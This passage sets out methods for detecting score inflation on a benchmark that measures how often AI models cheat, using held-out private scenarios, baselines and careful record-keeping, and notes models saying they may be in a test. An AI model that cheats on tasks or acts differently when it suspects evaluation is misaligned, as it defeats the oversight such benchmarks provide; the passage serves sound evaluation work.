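Developers will have trained the first models a new benchmark tests before any of its scores are public, so those models' scores could serve as a baseline. The baseline would be imperfect because developers already have other reasons to reduce cheating and may have trained on similar tasks. It could therefore reveal only inflation that arises after the benchmark's launch.

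With only 25 scenarios, a developer could also work on them one by one. For example, a model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 8.0%. Training it not to cheat in one of those two would halve the rate. Running the same scenarios more times wouldn't show whether the model had become more honest in general.

A benchmark maker could prepare to measure score inflation by writing a second set of scenarios before the launch, with different settings and opportunities to cheat, and running the same models on them without publishing the results. If a developer's first model cheats in 50% of runs on the public scenarios and 48% on the private ones, and its model a year later cheats in 10% and 30%, the public rate has fallen by 40 points and the private rate by 18. The difference suggests 22 points of inflation. This comparison works best with models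 that cheat often at the start, since a rate of 1% has almost no room to fall.

Some of the information will be impossible to recover if the maker doesn't keep it from the first test onward:

- the exact version of each model, the date of each test, and the settings, instructions and tools the model had
- a complete transcript of every run, so that a future grader can mark old and new runs by the same standard
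- the grader's own version and instructions, with a sample of its decisions that people have checked
- results for each scenario as well as the overall rate
- who has seen each scenario, including developers whose servers processed it
- how often each model said that it might be in a test

The transcripts matter most for models that developers offer only through their own servers. Once a developer withdraws such a model, outsiders can't give it new scenarios, so the benchmark maker has to run the private set while the model is still available.
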